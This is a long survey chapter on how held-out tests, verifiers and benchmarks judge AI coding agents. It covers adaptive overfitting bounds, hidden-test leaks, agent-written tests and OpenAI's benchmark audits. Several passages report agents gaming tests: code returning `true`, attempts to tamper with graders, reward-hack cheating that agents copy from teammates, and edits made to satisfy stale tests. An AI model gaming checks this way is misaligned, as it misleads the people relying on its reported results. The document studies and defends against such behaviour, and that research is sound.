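### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out test is independent of the agent only while its results don't influence what the agent submits. If the agent can try again after a rejection, the test becomes less independent, even if the only feedback is "pass" or "fail".

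The simplest problem is that an agent with enough attempts can pass held-out tests by luck, just as it can pass CI. Suppose an agent can't solve a task, but each of its wrong attempts has an independent 20% chance of passing the held-out tests. The chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. With three attempts, it is 49%.

Repeated attempts can greatly increase the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If the agent solves 80 of 100 tasks, as in the earlier example, and gets one attempt at each, about 5% of the programs such a suite accepts are wrong. If the agent gets ten attempts at each of the other 20 tasks, the suite accepts about 18 wrong programs, which is 18% of those it accepts. Limiting attempts helps, but it also stops agents that would have found the right answer on a later try.

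A suite that measures how often a program is right also becomes less accurate with reuse. Suppose a team draws 1,000 bills at random from those that `allocate` will have to split, and uses the share it gets right to estimate its accuracy on all such bills. Each time the agent submits a version, it learns only whether the score reached a pass mark. The possible error grows as follows:

1. For one program chosen without any feedback, the probability that the score is off by more than *ε* is at most 2exp(−2 × 1,000 × *ε*²). This is Hoeffding's inequality. Setting it to 5% gives *ε* = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or 4.3 percentage points.
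2. After *k* verdicts, the agent has seen one of up to 2*ᵏ* possible sequences of passes and failures. It could submit a different program after each sequence.
3. The error bound must hold for all of these programs, so the probability in the first step has to be multiplied by 2*ᵏ*.
4. Setting the result to 5% again gives *ε* = √((*k* ln 2 + ln 40) / 2,000).

The bound is 7.3 points after 10 verdicts and 19.1 points after 100, so a program that scores 95% after 100 verdicts might be right on only 76% of bills. The team would need almost 20,000 tests to bring the bound back to 4.3 points. Most of the increase comes from the feedback. If the team had chosen 100 programs in advance and tested them all, a bound covering all of them would be only 6.4 points.

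Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied what happens when analysts keep checking new ideas against the same held-out data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They proposed limiting what each check reveals. If the result on the held-out data is close to the result on the data the analyst can already see, the analyst learns only that the two agree. Otherwise the analyst gets the held-out result with random noise added. This allows many more checks before the held-out data stop giving reliable results.

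*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses the same problem in machine learning contests, where teams submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Its method shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a clear margin. With an ordinary leaderboard, the possible error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so it is ten times as large after 10,000 submissions as after 100. With the Ladder, the bound on the error grows by only about 26% over the same range. A coding agent scored this way would get less guidance, because a small but real improvement would look like no improvement.

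These bounds describe the worst case. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in the real contest they examined, although a deliberate attack quickly made its ordinary leaderboard inaccurate. The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample, but people usually write software tests to check particular cases. The 19.1-point figure therefore describes how weak the tests' guarantee is after 100 submissions, not how wrong a team's score will be.

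### StrongDM's scenarios

A team at StrongDM, a company that makes access-management software, forbids people to write or review code. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team's agents soon learned to pass narrow tests with code that just returned `true`. The team replaced many of its tests with scenarios, which describe how a user would work through a task from start to finish. McCarthy writes that the scenarios are "often stored outside the codebase (similar to a 'holdout' set in model training)".

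The software the agents write often uses AI itself, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. StrongDM therefore runs scenarios repeatedly and has a language model judge the results. StrongDM calls the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user "satisfaction". The team also built working copies of services such as Slack and Jira, which let it run thousands of scenarios an hour without affecting the real services.

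In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), who visited the team, compares the scenarios to an outside quality-assurance team that tries hard to break the product. He is less convinced by the cost. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI usage, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month.

In Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, Kahana mainly objects that the AI judge may miss the same problems as the agent that built the software. Adding more scenarios won't necessarily help. Critics raise the same objection to AI code review. Kahana also points out that no industry standard defines a good enough satisfaction score, and that it is unclear who is responsible when unreviewed security software fails.

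The first objection applies more to the AI judge than to hiding scenarios, since a scenario with a fixed expected result, such as "the refund leaves every balance at zero", needs no AI judge. The objection to the score is harder to answer. A satisfaction score of 99% might be fine for a program that drafts messages, but not if the other 1% is people getting into other people's accounts. McCarthy gives no figures for how many faults reached customers, so outsiders can't tell how well the method works.

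### Returning counterexamples

An agent that never learns why its work failed may be unable to fix it. Sion and April propose giving it a counterexample while keeping the test code hidden. The verifier returns the smallest input that reproduces the fault, what the program did, and which guarantee it broke, but doesn't suggest a fix. The agent then repairs the program, and the verifier runs the full suite again. Sion and April limit the number of rounds and report any guarantee that is still broken at the end.

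For `allocate`, a counterexample could show that charging and refunding 100 cents among three people leaves `[1, 0, -1]`. An agent could fix the cause by splitting the positive amount and reversing the signs, so that refunds always match charges. It could also just add a special case for 100 cents. The test with 101 cents would catch the special case, but only if the agent hadn't seen that test. Each counterexample reveals part of the suite, so the verifier needs to keep other tests of the same requirement hidden.

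Even very limited test feedback can change what an agent builds. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a web data table as a library, meaning code that other programs can reuse. The researchers wrote 222 tests, which ran on a small demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In some runs, the agents could execute the tests and see each test's name and result, but never its code.

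All six runs without access to the tests produced real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. With access, 11 of 12 runs passed at least 221. In the other run, the agent never ran the tests, but it built a real library and passed 161. In 7 of the 12 runs with access, the agent put some of the required behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the matching part of the library was missing or unused. One of those seven runs had no library at all.

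Ma and colleagues don't consider this cheating, because the pages behaved as the tests required. No test checked whether the behaviour came from the library. They exposed the problem by replacing a library function with one that did nothing. In one run, all 29 tests of column resizing still passed. In mutation testing terms, this was a surviving mutant, and it revealed an untested requirement, which keeping the test code secret couldn't have fixed.

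### Grading where the agent can't write

Hiding the tests offers limited protection if the agent can change the files the grader uses. Cole and colleagues therefore froze each submission and graded it on a separate system with a clean copy of the checking code. Some agents tried to tamper with the grading, but this never raised a score.

Hidden tests can also leak by accident. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives agents a series of requests for the same codebase. In its first version, the grader copied the hidden tests into the agent's workspace and left them there, so the agent could read them during the next request. They showed which old behaviour had to keep working and which names later tests would expect, though they didn't test the new request itself. The leak raised scores by 4 to 5 percentage points for the two models with clean results in both versions. In the second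 version, the grader copied the agent's work, added the tests only to the copy, and deleted the copy after grading.

Separate grading takes more computing time, and it can reject code that worked for the agent. In OWE-Bench, packages that the agent installed while working don't carry over to the grader, so a program that depends on one of them without declaring it will fail. A team may want that, since the program would probably fail on a customer's computer too, but the team should tell the agent in advance what the grading system contains.

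Separation doesn't slow the wear described earlier, because the agent still learns something from each verdict.

### Replacing used tests

The most direct remedy for an overused set of held-out tests is to write new tests. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes two ways to do this for specifications of AI agents, and holds out 30% to 60% of the tests. To measure performance, TDAD generates new tests for every trial and keeps the held-out ones fixed until the trial ends. In production, a held-out test that fails becomes visible, and the agent tries again.

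Making failed tests visible gives the agent useful information, but it uses up the held-out set. If 10 of 100 held-out tests become visible with each release, none remain after ten releases unless someone replaces them. The remaining tests are also the ones past versions passed, so they may be poor at finding the faults this agent tends to make.

For some requirements, hidden tests are easy to replace. A program can generate new bills for `allocate` and check that charging and refunding each one leaves zero, without anyone working out the expected shares. In equal three-way splits, every total that isn't divisible by three exposes the refund fault, so a handful of random bills would probably find it. Where someone has to work out each answer by hand, new tests take time and introduce new mistakes. They can also be easier or harder than the old ones, which makes scores from different versions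 difficult to compare. But a team that never replaces its tests also risks a published set ending up in a model's training data.

### After a cheat is accepted

A false accept can affect more than one change, because other agents may read the accepted code and copy it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete as specified.

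When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. In later rounds, agents could read their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching a cheat only partly stopped other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still cheated. In another, a note saying an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't say whether the cheat had been accepted, but 82% cheated if the record said it had.

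Cheating also carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% against 32%). Starting each task with a new agent may therefore limit the spread, as long as the new agent can't read the old cheat.

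The results varied widely between models and problems. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In large networks of agents, cheating spread on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on another. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and gave agents no honest way to pass every test. A real project with correct tests would give them less reason to cheat, so the 94% isn't an estimate of how often agents copy cheats in practice.

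Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, though none of the experiments tested this. For a team with unattended agents, this would mean keeping a change out of the shared codebase until it passes the hidden tests, even if it has passed CI. Rejected changes may need similar care, because on many projects they remain readable after the pull request is closed. Vaid leaves open whether removing them would stop agents from copying them.

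## Whether agents can check agents' code

Held-out tests need an author. Few teams have people to write them for every change, so the job often goes to another agent, or to the one that wrote the code. The usual objection to letting an agent test its own code combines three claims:

1. The agent works towards its own tests. It stops when they pass, and it can change the tests as well as the code. An agent whose `allocate` fails a refund test could simply delete the test.
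2. The code and the tests share a misreading, such as the one that rounds refunds down.
3. The agent tests only what it thought of. If it never considered charging and refunding the same bill, no test does so, whether or not the program gets this right.

Writing code to fit the tests, misreading the specification and missing tests are problems with different remedies. Hiding the tests stops the builder from working towards them, but a second agent could still misread the specification in the same way. Adding missing tests only requires someone to think of more cases, and even the same agent could do that on another try.

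Agents can game tests they wrote themselves, but some evidence suggests that this accounts for few of their failures. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that writes code and tests together and revises both, so when a test fails, it has to decide which of the two is wrong. It sometimes changed correct code to fit a wrong test, or dropped a valid test to keep faulty code, but these cases made up less than 10% of its failures. The most common failure was code that passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's hidden ones. The more likely causes are therefore missing tests and misreadings of the task shared by the code and the tests.

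### Valid tests that miss faults

TestSuiteBench, by Egashira and colleagues, can separate misreadings from missing tests. For each of 165 open-source command-line applications, an agent writes a complete test suite from a detailed specification, typically about 5,600 words long, without seeing the program. The researchers run the suite on the original program and on an average of 74 mutants, each breaking one requirement. A test that fails on the original program is invalid and doesn't count towards the mutation score. The agents also wrote programs from the same specifications, and the researchers ran those programs against existing reference tests.

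| Model | Mutants killed | Valid tests | Reference tests passed by the agent's own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

The better agents mostly understood the specifications, since their tests were valid and their programs passed most of the reference tests. Yet even their best test suites missed almost half of the mutants. Misreading the specifications can explain little of this, but it fits the claim that agents test only what they think of.

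Egashira and colleagues also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the original program to run while it wrote tests. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the mutation score only rose from 37.7% to 38.1%. Sol could run the original program to get the correct output for any input, but it still had to choose which inputs to test. For example, the code-search tool ast-grep has a command that accepts several files, and one mutant ignored all but the first. Sol tested the command with only one file, so its tests missed the mutant.

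Some tests used the right input but checked the output too loosely. For example, Opus had a program generate a script for the Elvish shell, then checked only that the script was long and mentioned some commands. A mutant that returned a script for a different shell passed.

Effort explains part of the difference between models. Opus wrote 9% fewer tests than the reference suites contained, and Sol wrote 80% fewer. Sol killed 31.3% of mutants at its lowest reasoning setting and 46.5% at its highest, which cost about five times as much. More tests aren't always better, though. A whole specification needs many, but a specific gap in a project's tests may need only a few good ones. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which asks agents to fill such gaps, stronger models wrote fewer and more precise tests.

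Opus's miss rate on real faults could be lower or higher than the 44.5% implied by its score of 55.5%. The researchers favoured mutants that few tests detect, and 73% of the mutants fail exactly one reference test. Faults that break more of a program would be easier to catch. But most real specifications are much less detailed than these. On 30 applications, replacing the specification with the developers' own documentation cut Sol's score from 25.5% to 4.0%.

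### Tests that treat a fault as correct

Many tools write tests by reading the finished code, which makes it easy to copy a fault into the expected answer. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this happens. They took 145 merged pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries, and planted small faults that the projects' own tests didn't catch. For each fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code from before the pull request and the faulty code from after it. It then wrote a test, with up to six turns to make it pass on the faulty code and run the changed lines. The researchers ran the finished tests on both the faulty and the correct version:

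| Result | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes only on the faulty code, so it enforces the fault | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Passes only on the correct code, so it reveals the fault | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes on both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails on both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Tests that enforced the fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that revealed it. In practice the ratio would be worse, because most such tools keep only tests that pass on the current code and would discard every test that reveals a fault. Of the tests such a tool would keep, 11% to 29% enforced the fault.

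In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test expected that error, so fixing the fault makes the test fail. Somebody then has to work out whether the fix or the test is wrong. An unattended agent might undo the fix to make the test pass.

The researchers then put the same faults into later versions of each project and ran the tests again. At the end of the study period, up to 49 pull requests and 14 months later, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced their fault. Most of the others no longer applied because someone had rewritten the faulty code. Only 7 of the 2,480 tests ever came to detect their fault. Because the researchers put the faults back each time, these figures measure how long a test can keep protecting a fault, not how long a real fault would survive. The projects' own tests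 would later have caught 36% of the faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

Haiku 4.5 is a small model and the planted faults were artificial, so the exact shares may not hold for stronger agents. But part of the cause is the rule that a test must pass on the current code, which would also apply to a stronger model. Charoosaei and colleagues suggest taking expected answers from the specification or the pull request's description, and reporting a failing test as a possible fault in the code. *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) describes TestAgent, which keeps valid failing tests and has found real bugs with them. Three models vote on failures, but their agreement is only fair to moderate (a kappa of 0.39 to 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

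### Checking that a test can fail

A common safeguard requires a new test to fail on the old code and pass on the new code. Suppose an agent repairs refunds in `allocate`. A test that expects `[-34, -33, -33]` meets this requirement, so it detects the repair. A test that only checks that the refund adds up to −100 passes on both versions, so it can't show whether the refunds were repaired.

The safeguard does little for a new function, because every test fails when the function doesn't exist yet. It also wouldn't stop tests that enforce a fault, because it shows only that a test detects the change, not that the change is correct. When Charoosaei and colleagues ran their fault-enforcing tests on the code from before the pull request, the faulty behaviour was absent in 99.8% of the cases they could compare. In those cases, the tests fail on the old code and pass on the new code, as the safeguard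 requires.

Another check is to plant faults in the code, as in mutation testing, and see whether the tests fail. The operator in the healthcare project that Ferris and Bonilla studied told them, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." The project recreated specific failures to confirm that the matching tests then failed. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends this especially when the same agent writes the code, writes the tests and judges the tests. Planted faults expose tests that check almost nothing. They are less useful for finding a wrong expected answer, because a test that wrongly expects `[-33, -33, -34]` will also fail when a planted fault breaks refunds in another way.

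### A verifier that starts fresh

Sion and April tested whether a separate agent writes better tests than the builder. They used three small Python services with ten requirements each, one for documents and payments, one for room bookings, and one for equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. A verifier then started in a new conversation, without the builder's reasoning or tests. It wrote some tests from the specification alone, and others after reading the program and seeing mutants that its tests had missed. The researchers ran all the tests on 46 faults that they or other AI models had planted in reference versions of the services.

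| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| Fresh verifier, from the specification only | 90.6% |
| Fresh verifier, with the program | 93.7% |
| Fresh verifier, in both steps | 95.4% |
| Verifier from another provider, in both steps | 85.1% |

The builder mostly missed subtle interactions between features. For example, the payment service had to recognise a repeated request from the same user, even after the user logged in again. The builder programmed this correctly but never tested it. Two planted faults tied such information to the login session instead of the user. The builder's tests caught neither fault in any of the five runs, while the fresh verifier caught them in 6 of 10 cases.

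The overall difference comes from 12 faults, of which the fresh verifier detected 11 more often than the builder did and one less often. The two tied on the other 34. There was no difference on the equipment service.

All 15 builder programs passed every hidden test, so the builder hadn't overfitted its tests or misread the specification in any way those tests could detect. Missing tests alone accounted for the difference. The experiment couldn't measure what share of the builder's real faults a verifier would catch, because there were none.

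Starting fresh may explain only part of the verifier's advantage. The verifier also used up to 126,000 extra tokens per service and learned which mutants its tests had missed, while the builder got no such feedback on its own tests. Giving the builder the same extra tokens and feedback in its original conversation would have separated the effect of independence from the effect of extra work.

Independent tests also blocked correct programs. At first, the fresh verifier's tests blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs. The researchers' software was running some tests without the inputs they needed, so those tests failed on every program. The researchers discovered this when a builder refused to change its code and explained why the tests were broken. After they fixed the problem, the verifier's tests still blocked 8 of the 15, although fewer than 1% of the tests were wrong. An acceptance rule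 therefore needs a way for the builder to dispute a test, and someone other than the builder to settle the dispute.

### Twenty requests in a row

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon studied agents that do make mistakes. They turned the histories of 140 open-source Python projects into 280 chains of 20 requests. An AI model wrote the specification for each request from tests the project's developers had added, which had to fail before the developers' change and pass after it. Agents received one request at a time, each in a new conversation, and built on whatever code they had left last time. Hidden tests ran after every request, but the agent never learned the result, and the next request followed even if its code had failed.

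Ten agents completed an average of 51% of the chains, where completing a chain means that the final code passed every hidden test. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 67%, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39%. Agents got through the whole chain without missing a request or breaking an earlier test in fewer than two in five attempts.

Much of this follows from repetition. An agent that succeeds on 95% of requests will get through 20 in a row only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Cuadron and Gupta found that the risk of a first failure stayed roughly constant along the chain, at about 3% to 6% per request on average. Compounding that risk over the chain predicts each model's share of flawless chains to within three percentage points. Agents sometimes repair an earlier fault, so more chains end in working code than are flawless throughout.

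The paper gives two success rates for single requests, 95% in the abstract and 66% to 84% in the main text, which probably count different things. Agents passed 93.2% to 96.5% of requests when they started from correct code written by the developers, which is close to the abstract's 95%. The lower range covers every request in a chain, including those that started from code with an earlier fault. A request seems to count as incomplete while any old test still fails, even if the new work is right. Across all chains, 18% of requests ended with an old failure and nothing newly broken.

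An undetected mistake also makes the next request more likely to fail. In a comparison of five models, agents failed the next request's own tests 27% of the time after a mistake and 9% of the time after verified work. Part of this gap exists because harder requests tend to follow mistakes, but the faulty code also contributes. When three of the models attempted the same requests on the developers' correct code, they failed 6% to 14% of them, compared with 22% to 29% on their own faulty code.

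Who had written the code mattered much less. When hidden tests had confirmed that an agent's code was right, the agent handled the next request almost as well working from that code as from the developers' code, with an average difference of one percentage point.

In 44% of first failures, the agent broke something that used to work, usually something it had built for an earlier request in a conversation it could no longer see. In one project, Claude Fable 5 only had to add a function for writing lists, but it noticed that two of the project's visible tests were failing and changed other code to make them pass. Those tests were out of date because an earlier request had deliberately changed the behaviour they checked, so the agent's fix undid that change. The agent was working towards the visible tests, although the benchmark made this more likely by hiding the updated versions.

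### What the agent's own passing tests show

The agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions whose last test run passed, 8.3% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions, so a passing run was almost no evidence that the work was correct.

*FeatureArc* (2026) also has agents build on their own earlier work and reports a similar pattern. Only 52.7% of stages that ended with a passing self-test also passed the hidden tests for the new feature, and this share dropped to 24.5% if the previous stage had failed. Among attempts at the same stage of the same task, 52.9% of those with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests, compared with 47.9% of those with a failing one.

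These results are consistent with Sion and April, whose builder's tests caught 85% of planted faults, because an agent fixes the mistakes its tests reveal and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes and its tests catch 17. It fixes those 17, and the other three go into the finished program. The tests caught 85% of the mistakes, but running them again won't catch any of the remaining three. Planted faults measure how well a suite would catch someone else's mistakes, which is useful for protecting the code against later changes, but not how many of the builder's own mistakes are left.

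Asking agents to write tests without seeing any code didn't solve the problem in BOBA. Four models wrote test suites from the specification alone, and only 30% to 56% of these suites accepted the developers' correct program. In TestSuiteBench, 96% of individual tests were valid, but a lower rate is expected for whole suites because one wrong test makes a suite reject a correct program. The BOBA suites rejected 13% to 84% of wrong programs, depending on the model, but each of these figures comes from 20 projects or fewer.

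### Agents as reviewers

A second agent can also review the finished code. Cuadron and Gupta had each of the ten models judge 2,180 programs, half of them wrong. Each wrong program was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. The reviewers could write and run tests, and weren't told which model had written the code. They were right 53% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

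Seven of the ten models accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Opus 5.5 did best, but it judged both programs in a pair correctly only 19% of the time.

These cases were difficult because every wrong program had already got past the agent that wrote it. Some of the programs may have met the specification. An AI model re-examined failures across the benchmark and attributed 17% of them to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. A reviewer can't find a fault that the specification doesn't define, but such cases are far too few to explain why the lenient reviewers accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong programs.

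The strict reviewers were much more lenient with their own code. They accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong programs, compared with 37% to 52% of other models' wrong programs. They also rejected fewer of their own correct programs. A reviewer that is a different model from the one that wrote the code would therefore reject more programs, both correct and wrong, without being much better at telling them apart.

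### One message from outside

The agents did better when told that they had made a mistake. In another version of the experiment, an agent whose code failed a request's hidden tests was told only that verification had failed and got one chance to repair the code. Average completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 percentage points depending on the model. However, the repairs also increased the share of chains in which a previously passing test began to fail, by 3 to 9 points.

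More specific feedback led to more repairs. In a separate experiment, GPT-5.6 repaired 30% of its mistakes after the bare message and 46% when the message also named the failing tests. With the bare message alone, it took three rounds to repair 44%. After repairing a mistake, an agent was no more likely to fail the next request than it was after verified work.

The hidden tests triggered these messages, so they were about as accurate as a verifier's messages could be. Cuadron and Gupta also simulated a verifier that caught every wrong submission but sometimes rejected a correct one. When it rejected one correct submission in ten, completion fell by at most two points, because agents rarely broke working code when asked to repair it. When it rejected half of the correct submissions, most of the benefit disappeared. GPT-6 Astra, as a reviewer, rejected 58% of correct programs and accepted 40%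 of wrong ones, so it would probably help less than any of these simulated verifiers. A customer who runs the program and sees a wrong bill could help more, even without knowing which line of code is wrong.

### Task size, the builder's strength and independence

How well agents check code depends partly on how much there is to check. The builder's tests caught 85% of planted faults in Sion and April's services, which had ten requirements each. In TestSuiteBench, where a typical specification has 23 sections, no suite caught more than 56% on average. The planted faults differed in difficulty, so size can't explain the whole difference. But within TestSuiteBench, scores also tended to be lower for longer specifications, more clearly for Sol (a correlation of −0.42) than for Opus (−0.16). SpecBench found its largest gaps between visible and held-out scores on large programs.

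Lines of code are only a rough measure of this difficulty. BOBA's projects were mostly small, with a median of about 1,200 lines at the start of a chain. The agents still struggled because 20 requests in a row depended on each other, and each new conversation began with no memory of the previous ones.

A stronger builder makes fewer mistakes and tends to write better tests, but its own passing tests aren't much more informative, because it has already fixed the mistakes those tests can find. In BOBA, a passing run lowered the failure rate by only a few tenths of a percentage point for both the best and the worst model. On a small task with a precise specification, a strong builder may leave almost nothing for a verifier to find, as in Sion and April's experiment. On longer work it still leaves mistakes, and other agents also have trouble finding them.

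The best-supported way to make the checking more independent is to write the tests without copying expected answers from the code. Starting in a fresh context also seems to help. There is much less evidence that using a model from another provider helps. In Sion and April's experiment, GPT-5.5 caught fewer faults than a fresh copy of the builder's own model. But the experiment included only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have been the weaker tester.

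*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) had similar findings for repairs to programs whose underlying libraries had changed. It compared each model's own tests with those of a separate writer. A model that misread the notes on a change tended to write tests that agreed with its misreading. On tasks where the small model Qwen3-8B had written at least one valid test, its tests let through about 10 of its 76 wrong repairs, compared with 2 for the separate writer's tests. But when every model's tests checked every model's repairs, there was no sign that a model's tests were especially likely to miss its own mistakes. The test writer's skill seemed to matter more than its independence.

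Separate agents can also make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's human programmers did in 1986. In TestSuiteBench, Opus's tests killed 54% of all mutants, and Sol's and Gemini's killed about 38% each. Together, the three suites killed 59%; they would have killed about 82% if their misses were independent. In BOBA, when two models both failed somewhere in a chain, they first failed at the same request 45% of the time, compared with 5% if their failures were unrelated.

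Models may make the same mistakes because they share training data, but also because some requirements are hard for everyone and some hidden tests are unfair. Whatever the cause, adding another model helps a team less than it would if the models' mistakes were unrelated. A team that can use only one verifier should probably choose the model that writes the best tests, even if the builder uses the same one.

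A fresh verifier can also find questions that no agent can answer. Sion and April deliberately left a few points open in one specification, such as whether an empty payment key is valid. The verifier often raised these points when it worked from the specification alone, but the builder never did. For `allocate`, a verifier could ask what it means to cut a refund to whole cents. Several agents might agree on an answer and still be wrong, so the person who wants the software should decide before anyone writes the test.

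## What makes an evaluation set discriminating

An evaluation set can be discriminating in two ways. Tests used to judge a change are discriminating if they pass correct code and fail incorrect code. A set of tasks used to measure agents is discriminating if better agents score higher on it. A set can have either property without the other.

Suppose three agents attempt 200 tasks as easy as splitting 100 cents equally, and all three solve every task. Even if the tests judge every solution correctly, the scores don't show which agent is best.

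Now suppose a set has 10,000 tasks and very poor tests, which accept 45% of wrong solutions and reject 45% of right ones. If the three agents correctly solve 90%, 70% and 50% of the tasks, they will score about 54%, 52% and 50%. With so many tasks, chance would rarely change that order, so the set can rank the agents correctly even though 45% of its verdicts are wrong.

That only works if the tests' mistakes affect every agent equally, and real mistakes often don't. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests to SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, and rescored its leaderboard. An IBM agent had led SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 23.67% to 23.00%. With the extra tests, it dropped to 22.33% and fell behind because some of its accepted fixes were wrong.

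### Why more failures are the suite's fault as agents improve

Suppose a suite accepts 20% of wrong changes and rejects 5% of right ones. The table shows what happens to 2,000 changes from agents of different quality:

| | 80% of changes right | 95% right | 99% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right changes accepted | 1,520 | 1,805 | 1,881 |
| Wrong changes accepted | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Right changes rejected | 80 | 95 | 99 |
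| Wrong changes rejected | 320 | 80 | 16 |
| Share of accepted changes that are wrong | 5% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| Share of rejections that are mistaken | 20% | 54% | 86% |

The suite is the same in all three columns. As before, accepted changes become more trustworthy as the agent improves, but rejections become less so, because fewer wrong changes are left to reject. When 80% of changes are right, the fault behind a rejection is usually in the code. At 95%, it is slightly more likely to be in the suite than in the code.

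The calculation keeps both error rates fixed, but a strong agent's remaining mistakes are probably subtler. The suite would then miss more of them, and an even larger share of its rejections would be mistaken. Because the suite rejects some correct code, even an agent that was always right would score only 95%, so scores near that limit depend as much on the tests as on the agent.

### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

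OpenAI ran into this problem with SWE-bench Verified, which it published in 2024 as a cleaner version of SWE-bench. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems from the original set, and OpenAI kept 500. According to *Multi-step SWE* (2026), the reviewers flagged 61.1% of the problems for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for descriptions that left too much out.

The review missed some flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, published in February, of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

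That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a model often failed. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of all 500. The true share could be higher, since nobody audited the other 362. If no agent could solve the flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing the new benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review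 found 249 broken (34.1%).

A model can pass a broken task. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro was 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were sound by the agents' count and 482 by the engineers'. The model therefore passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count and at least 105 by the second. Some of those passes may have been false accepts.

OpenAI's own models compete on both benchmarks, which is a reason for some caution. But the tasks are public, so anyone can check the examples.

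### Four kinds of flaw

OpenAI sorted most of the flaws in SWE-Bench Pro into four kinds. The examples below of the first two come from the February audit, which found the same problems.

- Overly strict tests reject code over details that the prompt never mentions. In a problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The original developers happened to write a function with that name, but the problem description doesn't ask for one. A correct fix without it fails before any test can run.
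- Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce. One pull request to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three faults in the same function. The task describes one of them, and the tests check all three.
- Low-coverage tests let incomplete work pass. Shi (2026), in *DeepSWE*, describes requests to support both synchronous calls, where the program waits for a result, and asynchronous ones, where it carries on in the meantime. Claude models sometimes built only the synchronous half. Tests that made only synchronous calls would accept it.
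- Misleading prompts ask for behaviour that the tests reject. For example, a bug report about `allocate` might say that 100 cents by `[1, 2, 4]` should give `[15, 28, 57]`, while the tests expect `[14, 29, 57]`. An agent that does what the report asks will fail.

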